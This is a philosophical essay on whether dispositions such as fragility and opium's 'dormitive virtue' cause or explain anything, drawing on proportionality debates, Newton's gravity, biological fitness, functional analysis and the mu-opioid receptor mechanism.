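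Three glasses illustrate this. Suppose that if the first had not had α, the glassmaker would have used β and it would still have broken. Its fragility made the difference, and α did not. The only alternative to the second was toughened glass. Without α, it would not have been fragile and would not have broken, so α and fragility both made a difference. The third has a structure so weak that a light tap breaks it, and the alternatives are ordinary fragile glasses, which would survive the tap. Its particular structure and its *extreme* fragility made the difference, but merely being fragile did not.

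It is odd for the cause of a glass breaking to depend on what else the glassmaker might have done. List and Menzies could reply that we always choose causes against a background of alternatives, as when we blame the gardener and not the Queen for not watering the flowers. This seems right about how we talk about causes, but Jackson can take it as a sign that List and Menzies are describing explanation and not what broke the glass.

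The account also doesn't answer every form of the exclusion argument. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that someone may say a lower-level property excludes others because it is *sufficient* for the effect, whether or not it makes a difference in List and Menzies's sense. Prior and colleagues argue in this way. To answer them, we have to deny that a sufficient condition excludes other causes. The pigeon example makes this easier, because the target's being scarlet was sufficient to make Sophie peck, but few people would infer that its being red was irrelevant.

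### Why proportionality cannot be a requirement

Yablo's stronger claim, that the "scarlet" explanation is *false*, is hard to accept. Woodward discusses an objection from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose that one quantity, *Y*, depends on another, *X*, so that *Y* is 6 when *X* is 3 and also when *X* is 22. If we set *X* to 3 and *Y* becomes 6, *X*'s being 3 seems to have caused this. Yet *Y* would also have been 6 if *X* had been 22, so on the strict view we should say only that *X*'s being 3 or 22 was the cause.

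Other examples in *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* suggest that the more general cause need not even be the better one to mention. Sophie might also peck if somebody fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. Saying that she pecked because she saw something red *or* somebody did one of these other things would be no improvement. Likewise, Socrates died because he drank hemlock, although another poison would also have killed him. If causes had to be as general as possible, historians would have to say that poison killed him and hemlock did not.

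If proportionality were the only measure of an explanation, Molière's candidate would have given a better answer than any chemist. Many substances make people sleep, so morphine is too specific, in the way that scarlet is. The property they all share is the power to make people sleep, which is the property the candidate cited.

Yablo later suggested weighing proportionality against naturalness, which is roughly how far a property marks a real similarity between things. Naturalness counts against the list of ways to make Sophie peck, since the items have little else in common, and against very mixed dispositions, such as a power to cause sleep by any means whatever. Fragility is harder to judge because brittle things differ in composition, but engineers find it useful to study how cracks spread in many of them.

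Woodward himself treats proportionality as a matter of degree. A causal claim is false if it asserts a dependence that does not exist, as when someone says that Sophie pecks at any coloured target. A claim that leaves out a dependence that does exist is also faulty, but it can still be true. "She pecked because it was scarlet" is true, although we would not learn from it that she pecks at other reds. This seems the most sensible version of the idea, since it allows "because of α" and "because it was fragile" both to be true of the glass, and we can choose between them by what we want to know.

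However, it also gives up much of what Yablo hoped for. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* explains that Woodward's later work no longer counts it as a fault to mention more detail than the effect requires. By that standard, the best explanation would be a complete description of every particle in the glass. Woodward replies that nobody ever has such a description, so the best explanations available in practice are about larger things. That gives a glassmaker good reason to talk about fragility, but the reason comes from the limits of what people can know rather than from what fragility does.

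### The two conductivities of a metal rod

The counterfactual test can mislead. In *Can the mind change the world?*, Block describes a rod that sets off a bomb by conducting heat, not electricity. The rod's electrical conductivity still passes the test, but only because its thermal conductivity rises and falls with it.

The link between the two conductivities is not far-fetched. In metals the same electrons carry most of the heat and all of the current. At a given temperature *T*, the thermal conductivity *κ* and the electrical conductivity *σ* are roughly proportional:

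*κ = LσT*

Here *L* is a constant with nearly the same value for many metals. If one metal has twice the electrical conductivity of another at the same temperature, it will usually have about twice the thermal conductivity.

Woodward's method separates thermal from electrical conductivity if we change the rod's material. Diamond conducts heat better than copper but hardly conducts electricity, so a diamond rod would still heat the bomb. If we could make a rod that conducted electricity as well as Block's but conducted very little heat, the bomb would stay cold. So the electrical conductivity makes no difference when we keep the thermal conductivity high, but lowering the thermal conductivity matters even if the electrical conductivity stays high.

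In the rod, electrical conductivity merely accompanies the real cause, thermal conductivity. Fragility might likewise merely accompany the structure of the glass, but the test that shows electrical conductivity to be idle does not show that fragility is. For that, we would have to keep α, remove the fragility and find that the glass still broke. According to the last row of the table, we cannot do this. (Packing the glass does not help, because it stops the breaking but leaves the glass fragile.) A sceptic can fairly reply that fragility has not passed a test that nobody can carry out. Still, the rod gives us no reason to think that fragility would fail.

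Naming a disposition may also tell us something new when we already know its basis. If we hear only that the bomb went off because of how electrons move in the rod's metal, we do not know whether heat or current set it off. If we hear that it went off because the rod conducted heat, we know it was heat.

### McKitrick's survey

In her 2005 survey, *Are Dispositions Causally Relevant?*, McKitrick considers six features that philosophers have proposed as marks of causal relevance: explanatory power, counterfactual dependence, lawfulness, exclusion, independence and minimal sufficiency. Whether dispositions count as causally relevant depends on which features an account uses. McKitrick concludes that they are relevant, based on the accounts she finds most plausible on other grounds.

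Fragility can explain why one glass broke and another did not. The breaking also depends on it counterfactually, since the glass would not have broken if it had not been fragile. If nothing interferes, fragility and a suitable blow are minimally sufficient for the breaking, meaning that they are enough together but neither is enough alone. Dispositions differ in lawfulness. Electrical resistance figures in a law of nature, Ohm's law, but the power to annoy an uncle does not figure in any.

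The troublesome features are exclusion (having no rival that is already sufficient) and independence (having no connection by definition with the effect). But exclusion is a premise of the argument from the underlying structure, independence is a premise of the argument from definition, and neither has much support apart from those arguments. So McKitrick's verdict is reasonable, and it does not depend on how many of the six tests dispositions pass.

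She later gave a more qualified answer. According to a description of her book *Dispositional Pluralism* that Zeringue (2018) posted, some dispositions are causally relevant to their manifestations and others are not. This is easier to believe than a single answer for resistance, fragility and the power to annoy someone.

### How much depends on the word "cause"

Jackson and Woodward could agree about everything that happens to the glass, including that the bonds gave way under the blow. They could also agree that a glass with structure β would have broken too and that a toughened one would not. But Jackson asks what produced the breaking, and Woodward asks what we could have changed to prevent it. The American philosopher Ned Hall has argued that people have two concepts of causation, production and dependence, and that the two usually go together. But if a plant dies because a gardener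 fails to water it, its death depends on the omission, though the omission doesn't produce the death, because the gardener did nothing to the plant.

If Hall is right that "cause" can mean either dependence or production, the answer to "Did fragility cause the breaking?" depends partly on which we mean. Fragility is a cause in the sense that the breaking depended on it. Whether it also produced the breaking is a separate question, and redefining "cause" will not answer it.

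Jackson's answer is less secure than the flask example suggests. He says that fragility only ensures the presence of a structure that produces the breaking. But the bonding depends on the particles in the glass, and slightly different arrangements of them would also have broken. So perhaps the bonding also only programs for the breaking. If Jackson wants to stop at the bonding, he needs a reason why production happens there and not at some higher or lower level. If he does not stop there, the bonding and the fragility are in the same position, and he can no longer say that only the bonding produced the breaking.

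None of this helps the examiner in Molière's play, who already knew that opium had a dormitive virtue. The candidate did name something that made a difference to whether the patient slept, and on Woodward's view this may well be a cause. The patient would have stayed awake if the opium had lacked this virtue, and he would still have slept if another sedative had given the dose the same virtue.

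## When naming a power is informative and when it is empty

Tintin's visitor learned something from hearing that the cup held a sleeping drug, but Molière's examiner learned nothing from hearing that opium has a dormitive virtue. We can work out what people learn from such a claim without deciding whether the power itself causes anything.

The claim that a drug has a power to make people sleep implies more than "he took it and slept". It implies that the drug made him sleep, rather than the circumstances in which he took it, that the drug will have the same effect on other occasions, and that something in the drug accounts for the effect. Researchers can test each of these implications, and any of them could be false.

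### A trial of a sleeping drug

In an imagined trial, 200 volunteers go to bed in a clinic at nine in the evening. Researchers give 100 of them, chosen at random, a pill containing a drug, and give the other 100 a placebo that looks the same. Neither the volunteers nor the nurses know who has taken which pill. At ten o'clock, 70 of the people who took the drug are asleep, compared with 30 of those who took the placebo.

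The 30 people who slept on the placebo probably did so because they were lying in a dark room, or because they thought they had taken a sleeping pill. About as many people in the drug group would have slept for the same reasons. If the drug did nothing, a gap of 40 between the groups would occur by luck in fewer than one trial in a million. But if 68 people had fallen asleep on the placebo, we would have no good reason to credit the drug, even though 70 of the 100 people who took it slept.

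Even if a drug has the power to cause sleep, that power may not explain why a particular person slept. Suppose Karl took the drug and slept. About 30 of the 70 sleepers would have slept anyway, so the chance that the drug caused his sleep is about 40 in 70, or 57%. The chance is higher if the drug also kept awake some people who would otherwise have slept.

To find out whether the drug works on other occasions, the researchers repeat the trial in another town, with new volunteers who lie down at noon. Fewer people in both groups will probably sleep, but a result of 45 and 5 would still support the claim. A result of 6 and 5 would suggest that the drug has no general power to make people sleep, or at most a power that depends on the time of day.

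A drug that works on only some people would have troubled earlier writers. Hutchison reports that they widely regarded occult powers as unreliable, partly because they trusted poor reports and partly because nobody had isolated the exact conditions in which the powers operate. Aquinas's argument about relics would imply that our drug has no power either. We can judge better by comparing how many people sleep in the drug and placebo groups. A partial effect can then be strong evidence of a power.

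The drug may still contain nothing that makes people drowsy. Suppose it is bitter and the placebo is not. Volunteers who notice the taste may guess that they have the drug, relax and fall asleep, in which case any bitter pill would work as well. The researchers can check this by making the placebo bitter too. If 70 people now sleep on the placebo, the taste and the volunteers' beliefs produced the effect. If the number stays at 30, the researchers can separate the drug into several extracts and test each one. If only one extract puts people to sleep, they know which one to study, though they do not yet know what is in it.

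Once the researchers have done all this, it would be useless to tell them that more people slept in the drug group because the drug has a sleep-inducing power, since they have just established that. But the same power might explain why the nurses had fewer calls from one ward than from another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophy* draws this distinction in discussing occult qualities. Critics of the scholastics objected that such a quality cannot explain the effects by which people define it. It might still explain other effects, so the critics may have been unfair when they sometimes said that it explains nothing at all.

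### Peirce and the abstract noun

*Peirce on Dormitive Virtue* (2009) reproduces a passage from C. S. Peirce's 1903 Harvard lectures that partly defends Molière's candidate. Peirce had once thought, like everybody else, that turning "opium puts people to sleep" into "opium has a dormitive virtue" changes only the wording. He became less sure when he analysed how mathematicians reason and found this "despised juggle of abstraction" in almost every really helpful step they take.

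Peirce used the term *hypostatic abstraction* for replacing a predicate, such as "is wise", with a noun for something the subject has, such as "wisdom". In *The Simplest Mathematics*, he complained that most modern logicians either left this operation to the grammarians or confused it with paying attention to one feature of a thing and disregarding the rest. Somebody who looks at a plum's colour and ignores its shape is still looking at a plum, whereas talking about purple introduces a new subject, and we can ask whether it is closer to blue than to red.

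A square piece of card shows why mathematicians need this. We can turn the card through 90 degrees, which is something we do to it. If we treat the quarter turn as an object and call it *r*, we can write down facts about it. Four quarter turns bring the card back to where it started, so, with 1 standing for leaving the card alone:

*r⁴ = 1*

We can also turn the card over, and call that *f*. Doing *r* and then *f* leaves the card in a different position from doing *f* and then *r*. There are exactly eight different ways to move the card so that it fits its original outline. Nobody could state or prove that result while "turn" was only a verb, because we have to count the turns and compare them.

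If we have a noun for opium's power to put people to sleep, we can ask whether the power is stronger in one batch than in another, whether it survives boiling, and whether another drug has it too. We could ask some of these questions with verbs alone, such as whether boiled opium puts as many people to sleep as raw opium does. But it is harder to ask what the power consists in without a word for it.

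Legg (1999), in *Extension, intension and dormitive virtue*, connects Peirce's point with a later dispute about what general words mean. Carnap and Quine were extensionalists, who hold, roughly, that the important thing about a word like "dormitive" is which things it applies to. Legg finds Peirce's view similar at first sight, except that Peirce insisted on hypostatic abstraction, which Legg describes as a crucial and largely unnoticed step in much working inference. It also allowed Peirce to get past Quine's division between things and attributes. This seems right about how enquiry works, since a chemist with a complete list of dormitive substances will want to know what they have in common. In asking this, the chemist is already treating an attribute as a thing to investigate.

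However, turning a verb into a noun does not show that there is anything in the object to find. Suppose ticket 4071 wins a fair lottery. We can turn "it won" into "it had a winning virtue" as easily as the candidate changed his verb, but nothing in the ticket made it win. Peirce did not think the candidate had explained anything, but he called the answer "good sound doctrine", meaning that something in opium must explain what people observe. That claim needs evidence like the trial, because the same claim about the ticket would be false.

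### Gravity and the charge of occult qualities

Isaac Newton explained the motions of the planets by gravity, a power by which all bodies attract one another, and admitted that he did not know how it worked. Leibniz did not object to this if "gravity" stood for some mechanism that nobody had yet found. He objected to a power that acts across empty space with no mechanism at all, which he thought would be a perpetual miracle, and he called it a scholastic occult quality. Hutchison explains that by this time the meaning of "occult" had changed from something people could not perceive to something they could not understand.

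Newton agreed with Leibniz about the scholastics. He wrote in *Opticks* that to credit every species of thing with its own hidden quality is to "tell us nothing". But he thought it would be a great step to derive two or three general principles of motion from observation and then show how the behaviour of all bodies follows from them, even if the causes of those principles remained unknown. Molière's candidate needs one virtue for opium, another for rhubarb and a new one for each further drug, whereas Newton used a single power to explain falling stones, the planets, comets and the tides.

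He also stated how strong it is. In modern notation, the force between two bodies with masses *m₁* and *m₂* at a distance *r* is

*F = G m₁m₂ / r²*

where *G* is a constant. The Moon provides a test. It is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as a stone on the ground is, so the Earth should give it 1/60², or 1/3,600, of the stone's acceleration. A stone falls about 4.9 metres in its first second. Distance fallen increases with the square of the time, so in its first 60 seconds the Moon should fall

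*4.9 × 60² / 3,600 = 4.9 metres*

towards the Earth, measured from the straight line it would otherwise follow. Anyone who knows the size of the Moon's orbit and the length of the month can calculate how far it really falls, and the answer is about 4.9 metres. Had it been ten, Newton would have been wrong. Nobody could have made such a mistake by saying only that heavy things have a power to fall.

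An early defence of Newton's theory, which Brading (2018) translated, mentions another success. Newton calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb each other's courses when they came into conjunction, and lived to see it happen. (Astronomers could not fully account for the motions of these two planets until Laplace did so in the 1780s.)

Leibniz preferred to explain the orbits by vortices, whirlpools of fine invisible matter that carry the planets round the Sun. This explanation supplies a mechanism, but Newton argued in the *'General Scholium' from the Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy* that the whirlpools would have to turn at two different rates. A line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. For a vortex to move a planet this way, the period of each part of the vortex must increase with the square of its distance from the Sun. However, the planets'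 own periods increase with the distance to the power 3/2. At four times the distance, the area rule requires a period 4² = 16 times as long, but the planets' periods are only 4^(3/2) = 8 times as long. Comets are a further problem, because they cross the heavens in every direction as if no whirlpool were there.

Roger Cotes, who edited the second edition of Newton's *Principia*, said that a cause is occult if people have only imagined it and not shown that it exists, so the charge applies to vortices and not to gravity. *Gravity, Occult Qualities, and Newton's Ontology of Powers* is about Newton's own, different reply, that gravity is no more mysterious than inertia or impenetrability, the power of a body to keep others out of its place. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to explain everything by bodies pushing one another, since that explanation relies on impenetrability without explaining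 it, but it does not make gravity any easier to understand.

Leibniz was right that Newton had left the cause of gravity unexplained. More than two centuries later, Einstein's answer was that mass curves space and time, which is not the kind of mechanism Leibniz wanted. But Newton could rule out some possible causes of this power before anybody knew the actual one. Mechanical causes usually act on the surfaces of things, as wind does on a sail. Gravity depends on the whole quantity of matter in a body, so its cause must reach the centres of the Sun and the planets without losing strength.

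### Survival of the fittest

Critics of Darwin made a complaint much like the one against Molière's doctors. In 1864 Herbert Spencer summed up the theory of natural selection as the survival of the fittest. Biologists too often defined the fittest organisms as the ones that leave the most offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* quotes C. H. Waddington, who wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation". On this definition, Darwin's theory seems to reduce to the tautology that the organisms that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring.

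Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, answered that fitness is a propensity, meaning a disposition that works with a certain probability. A fit organism may be unlucky and leave no offspring, just as a fragile glass may never break. On a simple version of their definition, one organism is fitter than another in a given environment if it has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring.

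Suppose a green beetle and a brown beetle live on green leaves, where birds find the brown one more easily. Each beetle has two possible numbers of offspring, each with a probability of one half.

| Beetle | Possible offspring | Expected offspring | Actual offspring this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 4 or 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Brown | 3 or 1 | 2 | 3 |

The brown beetle has left more offspring, but the green one is still fitter. The brown beetle leaves more offspring in only one of the four equally likely combinations, when it has three and the green beetle has two. So the green beetle had a three in four chance of leaving more. With 100 beetles of each colour, we would expect about 300 green offspring and 200 brown, and luck would almost never reverse the order. "The fitter beetle left more offspring" is not a tautology, because it is false in this case.

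Even so, "fitter organisms will *probably* leave more offspring" still follows from the definition. Elliott Sober has suggested that such a principle may be a necessary truth and yet help to explain how populations evolve. The claim that green beetles are fitter than brown ones on these leaves also has content. Somebody has to find it out, just as researchers had to find out that the drug is dormitive, and it would be false if the birds hunted by smell. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, holds that the propensity view solves the problem of circularity, and defines fitness as an ability that organisms have because of their heritable physical traits. On this definition, biologists can study the beetles' colour and the birds' eyesight as well as count the young.

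Suppose biologists find one type of organism outbreeding another by seven to three, but in the next generation the two types have equal numbers of offspring. The original ratio may reflect a real difference in fitness, with the later equal numbers due to chance, which biologists call drift. Or the original ratio may itself have been due to drift. If the only evidence is earlier counts of offspring, the same doubt applies to every one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that biologists can escape this regress only if they have some other way to tell which organisms are better suited to their surroundings.

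Fitness depends on how much the number of offspring varies as well as on its average, which complicates the definition. Brandon compared an organism that leaves two offspring every year with one that leaves one and three in alternate years. Both average two a year. But if their descendants breed in the same pattern and each parent dies after breeding, then after two years the steady line has 2 × 2 = 4 members and the alternating line has 1 × 3 = 3, and the gap keeps widening. Brandon allowed for this by subtracting from the average an unspecified function of the variation, which biologists would have to work out for each case. Critics objected that this gave a long list of ways to measure fitness but no definition of it.

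Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed a general definition in 2013. In simplified form, it is

*F = exp( lim (1/t) × E[ln φ(t)] )*

where φ(*t*) is the number of descendants after *t* generations, E is the average over all the ways the line might develop, weighted by their probabilities, and the limit is what the expression approaches as *t* grows. Roughly, *F* is the factor by which a line multiplies per generation in the long run. It is 2 for the steady line and √(1 × 3), or about 1.73, for the alternating one. The definition works only under certain conditions, for example that the population does not fluctuate chaotically. But fitness is not an empty notion merely because it took biologists and philosophers decades to state it exactly.

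### Four tests

The drug, gravity and fitness suggest four questions to ask whenever somebody explains something by a power:

1. Is there evidence for the power besides the behaviour it is supposed to explain?
2. Does it rule out rival explanations?
3. Can we use it to predict new cases?
4. Does it point to a basis that somebody could look for?

Whether we have other evidence for a power depends on what we want to explain. If we want to know why Karl slept on Tuesday, the results from the other 199 volunteers are evidence that the drug has the power. If we want to know why more people slept on the drug than on the placebo, those results are part of what we are explaining, so we need other evidence, such as a finding that the drug slows people's reactions. Molière's examiner asked why opium makes people sleep *in general*, so all the evidence the candidate was likely to have was part of what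 he had to explain.

To rule out a rival explanation, we need to be able to say what would have happened if it had been true. The placebo group shows what would have happened if the quiet room had been responsible, and the calculation about periods does the same for vortices. If we could cite a power whatever happened, citing it would not rule out any rival.

Some predictions are more specific than others. Knowing the drug's power, we can predict only that more people will sleep with it than without it, while Newton could predict how far the Moon falls in a minute. This is a good reason to think he said much more about gravity than the researchers have said about their drug, although he knew no more about what caused gravity than they know about what gives the drug its power.

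Naming a power is informative if we can learn from it where to look for the power's basis and what would count as finding one. No one needs to have found the basis already, or Newton's appeal to gravity would count as empty. The power doesn't even need to have a basis, since electric charge may have none distinct from itself. If physicists look for parts inside an electron and find none, they have still learned something about charge.

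The lottery ticket fails all four tests. Our only evidence for its winning virtue is that it won. Its owner would have credited it with that virtue whether the draw had been fair, somebody had rigged it, or the machine had jammed. The ticket was valid for one draw, so there are no new cases to predict, and a chemist who analysed the paper would not know what to look for. A claim that ball 17 tends to come out of a drum of numbered balls would be different, because we could watch further draws to see whether it comes out more often than the others, and we could weigh it.

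Molière's candidate does somewhat better, since his answer rules out a sugar pill and directs attention to the opium. But he offers no separate evidence and no prediction the examiner could not already make.

Even when a claim passes every test, a critic can still object that we could state everything the researchers learned without mentioning a power, by saying that something in the drug raises the number of sleepers from 30 to 70 in certain conditions. We could, but that statement spells out much of what "it has a power to make people sleep" means, so the claim was not empty. The critic has a better case if he means that we shouldn't count the power as another ingredient of the pill. The tests also don't show whether a power is a cause. Mohan Matthen and André Ariew, for example, accept that biologists can use the fitness of a trait to make predictions, but hold that fitness measures evolutionary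 change and does not cause it.

He may also object that a single name can cover several different powers. Suppose many of the volunteers had toothache. The drug might have made them drowsy, or it might have dulled their pain enough for them to fall asleep. Either way, 70 people might have slept on the drug and 30 on the placebo, and we would have called the drug dormitive. The researchers could find out which power it has by repeating the trial with people who are not in pain. If the drug did not help them sleep, we would have to say that it has a power to relieve pain, and that people in pain sleep better when the pain is relieved.

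## Explaining a capacity by its parts and combining capacities

The researchers in the imagined trial could show that their drug has a power to make people sleep without knowing how it does so. The American philosopher Robert Cummins thinks that in sciences such as psychology, most of the work is explaining how. Nobody needs an experiment to discover that people can see depth or learn a language, but explaining how they do it is very hard. In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000), he argues that capacities are the main things psychologists have to explain, whereas the candidate in Molière's scene uses a capacity as the explanation.

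Cummins turns the opium joke against the view that scientists explain events by bringing them under laws. According to psychology's Law of Effect, animals do more of what earns them a reward. If a pigeon pecks a key more often after getting food for it, we can learn from the law that rewarded animals generally do this, but not why they do. Similarly, people who watch a mouth forming one consonant while listening to another tend to hear something like the one they see. Psychologists call this the McGurk effect, but nobody would cite it to explain one listener's mistake, because the mistake is an instance of the effect.

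He goes too far when he concludes that laws never explain in this way, and his own earlier paper, *Functional Analysis* (1975), contains a counterexample. Some things, such as corks, rise when released under water. Suppose a cork weighs 1 newton and displaces 4 newtons of water. By Archimedes' principle, the water pushes it up with a force of 4 newtons. Subtracting the cork's weight leaves a net upward force of 3 newtons, so the cork rises. This explanation relies on laws that apply to all bodies, not only corks. The Law of Effect, by contrast, describes one special kind of system, an animal that learns, so it is one more fact about that system to explain.

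### A machine that multiplies

For more complicated capacities, Cummins recommends what he calls functional analysis. We break the capacity down into simpler capacities of the thing or its parts, and show how exercising these in an organised way amounts to exercising the original. An assembly line can build a car although no worker on it can, because each worker can do one task and the line puts the tasks in order.

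Cummins mentions multiplying machines to make a different point, but they are also a good example for following an analysis down to its lowest level. Suppose we build one out of relays, the electric switches used in old telephone exchanges, and use it to multiply 12 by 7.

1. The machine multiplies by adding. It starts at 0, adds 7, takes one off a counter that began at 12, and repeats this until the counter reaches 0. The total is then 84.
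2. It adds two numbers by adding their digits. It stores numbers in binary, which has only the digits 0 and 1, and works from right to left, writing one digit and carrying another, as children do on paper.
3. It adds two digits with switches. Only 1 + 1 produces a carry, so the "carry" wire has two switches in a row, and current gets through only if both are closed. The digit to write down is 1 if exactly one of the two digits is 1, and the pair of switches that control a staircase light can be wired to do this. A few more switches deal with a carry from the previous column.
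4. Each switch closes when current flows through a coil beside it. The current turns the coil into a magnet, which pulls an iron arm against a contact.

At the fourth step we stop analysing and explain the relay as we explained the cork, by the properties of iron and copper and by laws that apply to everything. Cummins insists that an analysis must eventually reach this point. Otherwise we have no reason to think we have described how *this* machine multiplies, rather than how some machine might.

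Another machine might work out 12 × 7 by the method children learn at school, adding 2 × 7 and 10 × 7. It would give the same answers as the first machine, but its timing would differ. The first machine takes about twice as long over 24 × 7 as over 12 × 7 because it does twice as many additions, whereas the second takes about as long over both because 12 and 24 each have two digits. These times are good evidence about which analysis is right, although no one would develop a theory of multiplication to explain them. They are not conclusive, since somebody could build a third machine that uses the school method and delays its answers to imitate the first.

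The simpler capacities need not belong to separate parts. To multiply 27 by 32 on paper, a person has to multiply 2 by 7, among other things, but as far as anyone knows, no part of the brain is dedicated to that step. Cummins therefore distinguishes analysing a capacity from dividing the thing that has it into parts.

### One dormitive virtue or many?

A critic might object that we have explained the power to multiply by a power to add, and the power to add by a power to pass current, and so have replaced one dormitive virtue with several hundred.

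Molière's candidate explained opium's power to cause sleep by a power to cause sleep. When we explain how a machine multiplies by what its relays can do, we cite a different capacity, because a relay cannot multiply, or even add. It can only close when current flows through its coil. The same relays would connect telephone calls if we wired them differently, so much of the explanation is in the wiring, which a critic who compares the two explanations leaves out.

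The charge is sometimes fair, though. Cummins holds that an analysis is more interesting the simpler the parts' capacities are than the capacity we are explaining, the more they differ from it in kind, and the more complex the organisation that connects them to it. He gives an example that fails on all three counts, in which every part of a mammal's circulatory system makes a sound and these sounds together make up a "circulatory noise". The noise can speed up and slow down because the heart can beat faster and slower. This analysis is true, but it explains a capacity to make noise by the parts' capacities to make noise. Similarly, Molière's candidate would not have improved his answer by saying that a spoonful of opium makes people sleep because each grain has a little dormitive virtue.

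The complaint would also apply if we said that our machine multiplies because it contains a multiplying unit. That would help a repairer find the right part to open, but it wouldn't explain how the machine multiplies, because we would still need to know how the unit multiplies.

A critic can still point out that every analysis ends with an unexplained power. Relays work because of what electric charges do, and charge may have no basis distinct from itself. Cummins accepts something like this, since he thinks that at the fundamental level we can only state how things are. But the same few powers of charged particles ultimately explain the behavior of relays, glass and opium, so they account for many different effects, as Newton's gravity did and the candidate's virtues did not.

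### What opium does to nerve cells

Opium is the dried juice of a poppy, and morphine is its main active ingredient. The German pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner isolated morphine in the early nineteenth century and named it after Morpheus, the god of dreams. Morphine acts mostly on the *mu-opioid receptor*, a protein on the surface of certain nerve cells that normally responds to opioids the body makes.

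*Molecular and cellular basis of mu-opioid receptor signaling* (2025) describes what happens when an opioid activates the receptor. Potassium channels open and let potassium ions out of the cell. These ions carry a positive charge, so the inside of the cell becomes more negative and the cell is less likely to fire. At the cell's endings, calcium channels close, so less calcium enters and the cell releases less of the chemical it uses to signal to its neighbours.

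Whether this causes drowsiness depends on which cells it affects. One likely place is the locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem cells that helps keep the brain awake. According to *Functional Neuroanatomy of the Noradrenergic Locus Coeruleus*, these cells have mu receptors and morphine reduces their activity. Another is the basal forebrain, which supplies the cortex with acetylcholine, a chemical the cortex needs to stay alert. Osman, Baghdoyan and Lydic (2005), in *Morphine inhibits acetylcholine release in rat prefrontal cortex*, reported that morphine lowers this supply even when given only to the basal forebrain. Pain also keeps people awake, and *Electrocortical changes associating sedation and respiratory depression by the opioid analgesic fentanyl* (2019) suggests that opioids may sedate partly by quieting pain pathways that affect arousal. How much each route contributes is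 still uncertain.

We can now give the doctor's question a better answer. Opium makes people drowsy because it contains morphine, which activates mu receptors on cells that help keep the brain awake, and this makes the cells fire less.

The doctor's question also assumed too much. Morphine makes people drowsy, but it reduces their deep sleep and REM sleep, the stage in which most vivid dreams occur. In mice it does nearly the opposite of what the doctor expected. Tadic, Walz and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated morphine reorganizes sleep-wake states, cortical and central medial thalamic oscillations*, recorded the brain activity of mice for 24 hours after a first and a fourth injection. The mice ran about and stayed awake more, with less non-REM sleep and no REM sleep, and caught up on sleep later. *NOP agonist AT-403 promoted sleep in lactic acid-induced acute pain model* (2025) likewise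 reports that morphine doses of 1 to 10 milligrams per kilogram kept animals awake when they were not in pain.

Part of the reason may be that morphine also quiets cells that promote sleep. *Mu-opioid receptor-expressing neurons in the paraventricular thalamus modulate chronic morphine-induced wake alterations* (2023) reports this from earlier work on rats. The same action on a cell can therefore push an animal towards sleep or away from it, depending on the cell. A claim about opium's dormitive virtue needs to specify the animal and the dose, and probably whether the patient is in pain.

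### Mice without the receptor

Sora, Takahashi and colleagues (1997), in *Opiate receptor knockout mice define μ receptor roles in endogenous nociceptive responses*, tested whether morphine relieves pain through the mu receptor by breeding mice in which they had disrupted the gene for that receptor. Mice with one working copy of the gene had about 54% of the normal number of mu receptors, and mice with no working copy had none. Both groups had nearly normal numbers of the other two main types of opioid receptor, kappa and delta, so the experimenters could attribute a difference in morphine's effects to the missing mu receptors.

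Researchers gave the mice morphine and used two standard heat tests, which measure how soon a mouse flicks its tail away from a source of heat and how soon it reacts to standing on a hot plate. Morphine delays both reactions in normal mice. In the mice with no mu receptors, it gave no significant pain relief on either test. In the mice with about half the usual number, it still relieved pain, but the relation between dose and effect had shifted.

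This is strong evidence about pain relief, but a drug could lose its effect on pain and still make an animal drowsy by another route. Romberg, Sarton and colleagues (2003) compared 18 mice lacking the receptor with 20 normal littermates, and found that morphine weakened the control of breathing only in the normal ones. *Exploring Pharmacological Functions of Alternatively Spliced Variants* (2022) reports that the first mice bred without the receptor also did not become physically dependent on morphine. None of these effects is sleep, and morphine tends to keep mice awake, so mice are poorly suited to testing what Molière's candidate said about opium. Better evidence about human drowsiness comes from naloxone, a drug that occupies opioid receptors without activating them. Doctors give it to people who have overdosed on opioids, and it reverses their sedation as well as their slow breathing.

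The candidate was right that something in the opium is responsible, but he left out the patient's contribution. The mice without mu receptors got the same drug as their littermates but felt the heat as soon as they would have without the drug. The susceptibility that corresponds to the drug's power to relieve pain consists largely in having these receptors.

We can also use the mechanism to make predictions that we couldn't make from the word "dormitive". We can expect naloxone to block the effect, and a synthetic drug such as fentanyl to produce it if it activates the same receptor. We can also look for where an effect arises. *Mu Opioid Receptors on Primary Afferent Nav1.8 Neurons Contribute to Opiate-Induced Analgesia* reports that mice lacking the receptor only on certain pain-sensing nerve cells outside the brain and spinal cord got as much relief from brief pain with morphine as normal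 mice did. So morphine must relieve that kind of pain by acting somewhere else.

### Taking a capacity out of the laboratory

Physicists and pharmacologists learn most about a cause by studying it in as much isolation as possible, and then rely on what they have learned where many other causes are acting. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright argued in 1989 that this makes sense only if a cause has "a fixed capacity that it carries with it from situation to situation".

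Hüttemann, in *The Return of Causal Powers?*, considers this the most convincing argument for dispositions, and works it out for Galileo's law of falling bodies:

*s = ½gt²*

Here *s* is the distance fallen, *t* the time and *g* about 9.8 metres per second squared. In a vacuum, a stone and a sheet of paper both fall 19.6 metres in two seconds, but in air the paper falls much less far. The law is therefore false if it is about all falling bodies, but if it is only about bodies in a vacuum, it is hard to see why anybody should use it to work out how things fall in air. To avoid this problem, Hüttemann reads the law as the claim that falling bodies are *disposed* to fall in this way. The paper has the disposition in air too, but the air keeps it from showing fully.

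John Stuart Mill had made much the same point about balloons in 1836. The real law is that heavy bodies *tend* to fall, and a rising balloon is no exception, because it still has that tendency while the air pushes it up. The cork that rises through the water is likewise still heavy.

John Earman and John Roberts object to this. Knowing that a body has a tendency seems to be little help in working out what it actually does, because another tendency may be stronger. Hüttemann answers that in physics we usually have rules for combining tendencies, such as the rule for combining two forces on one body.

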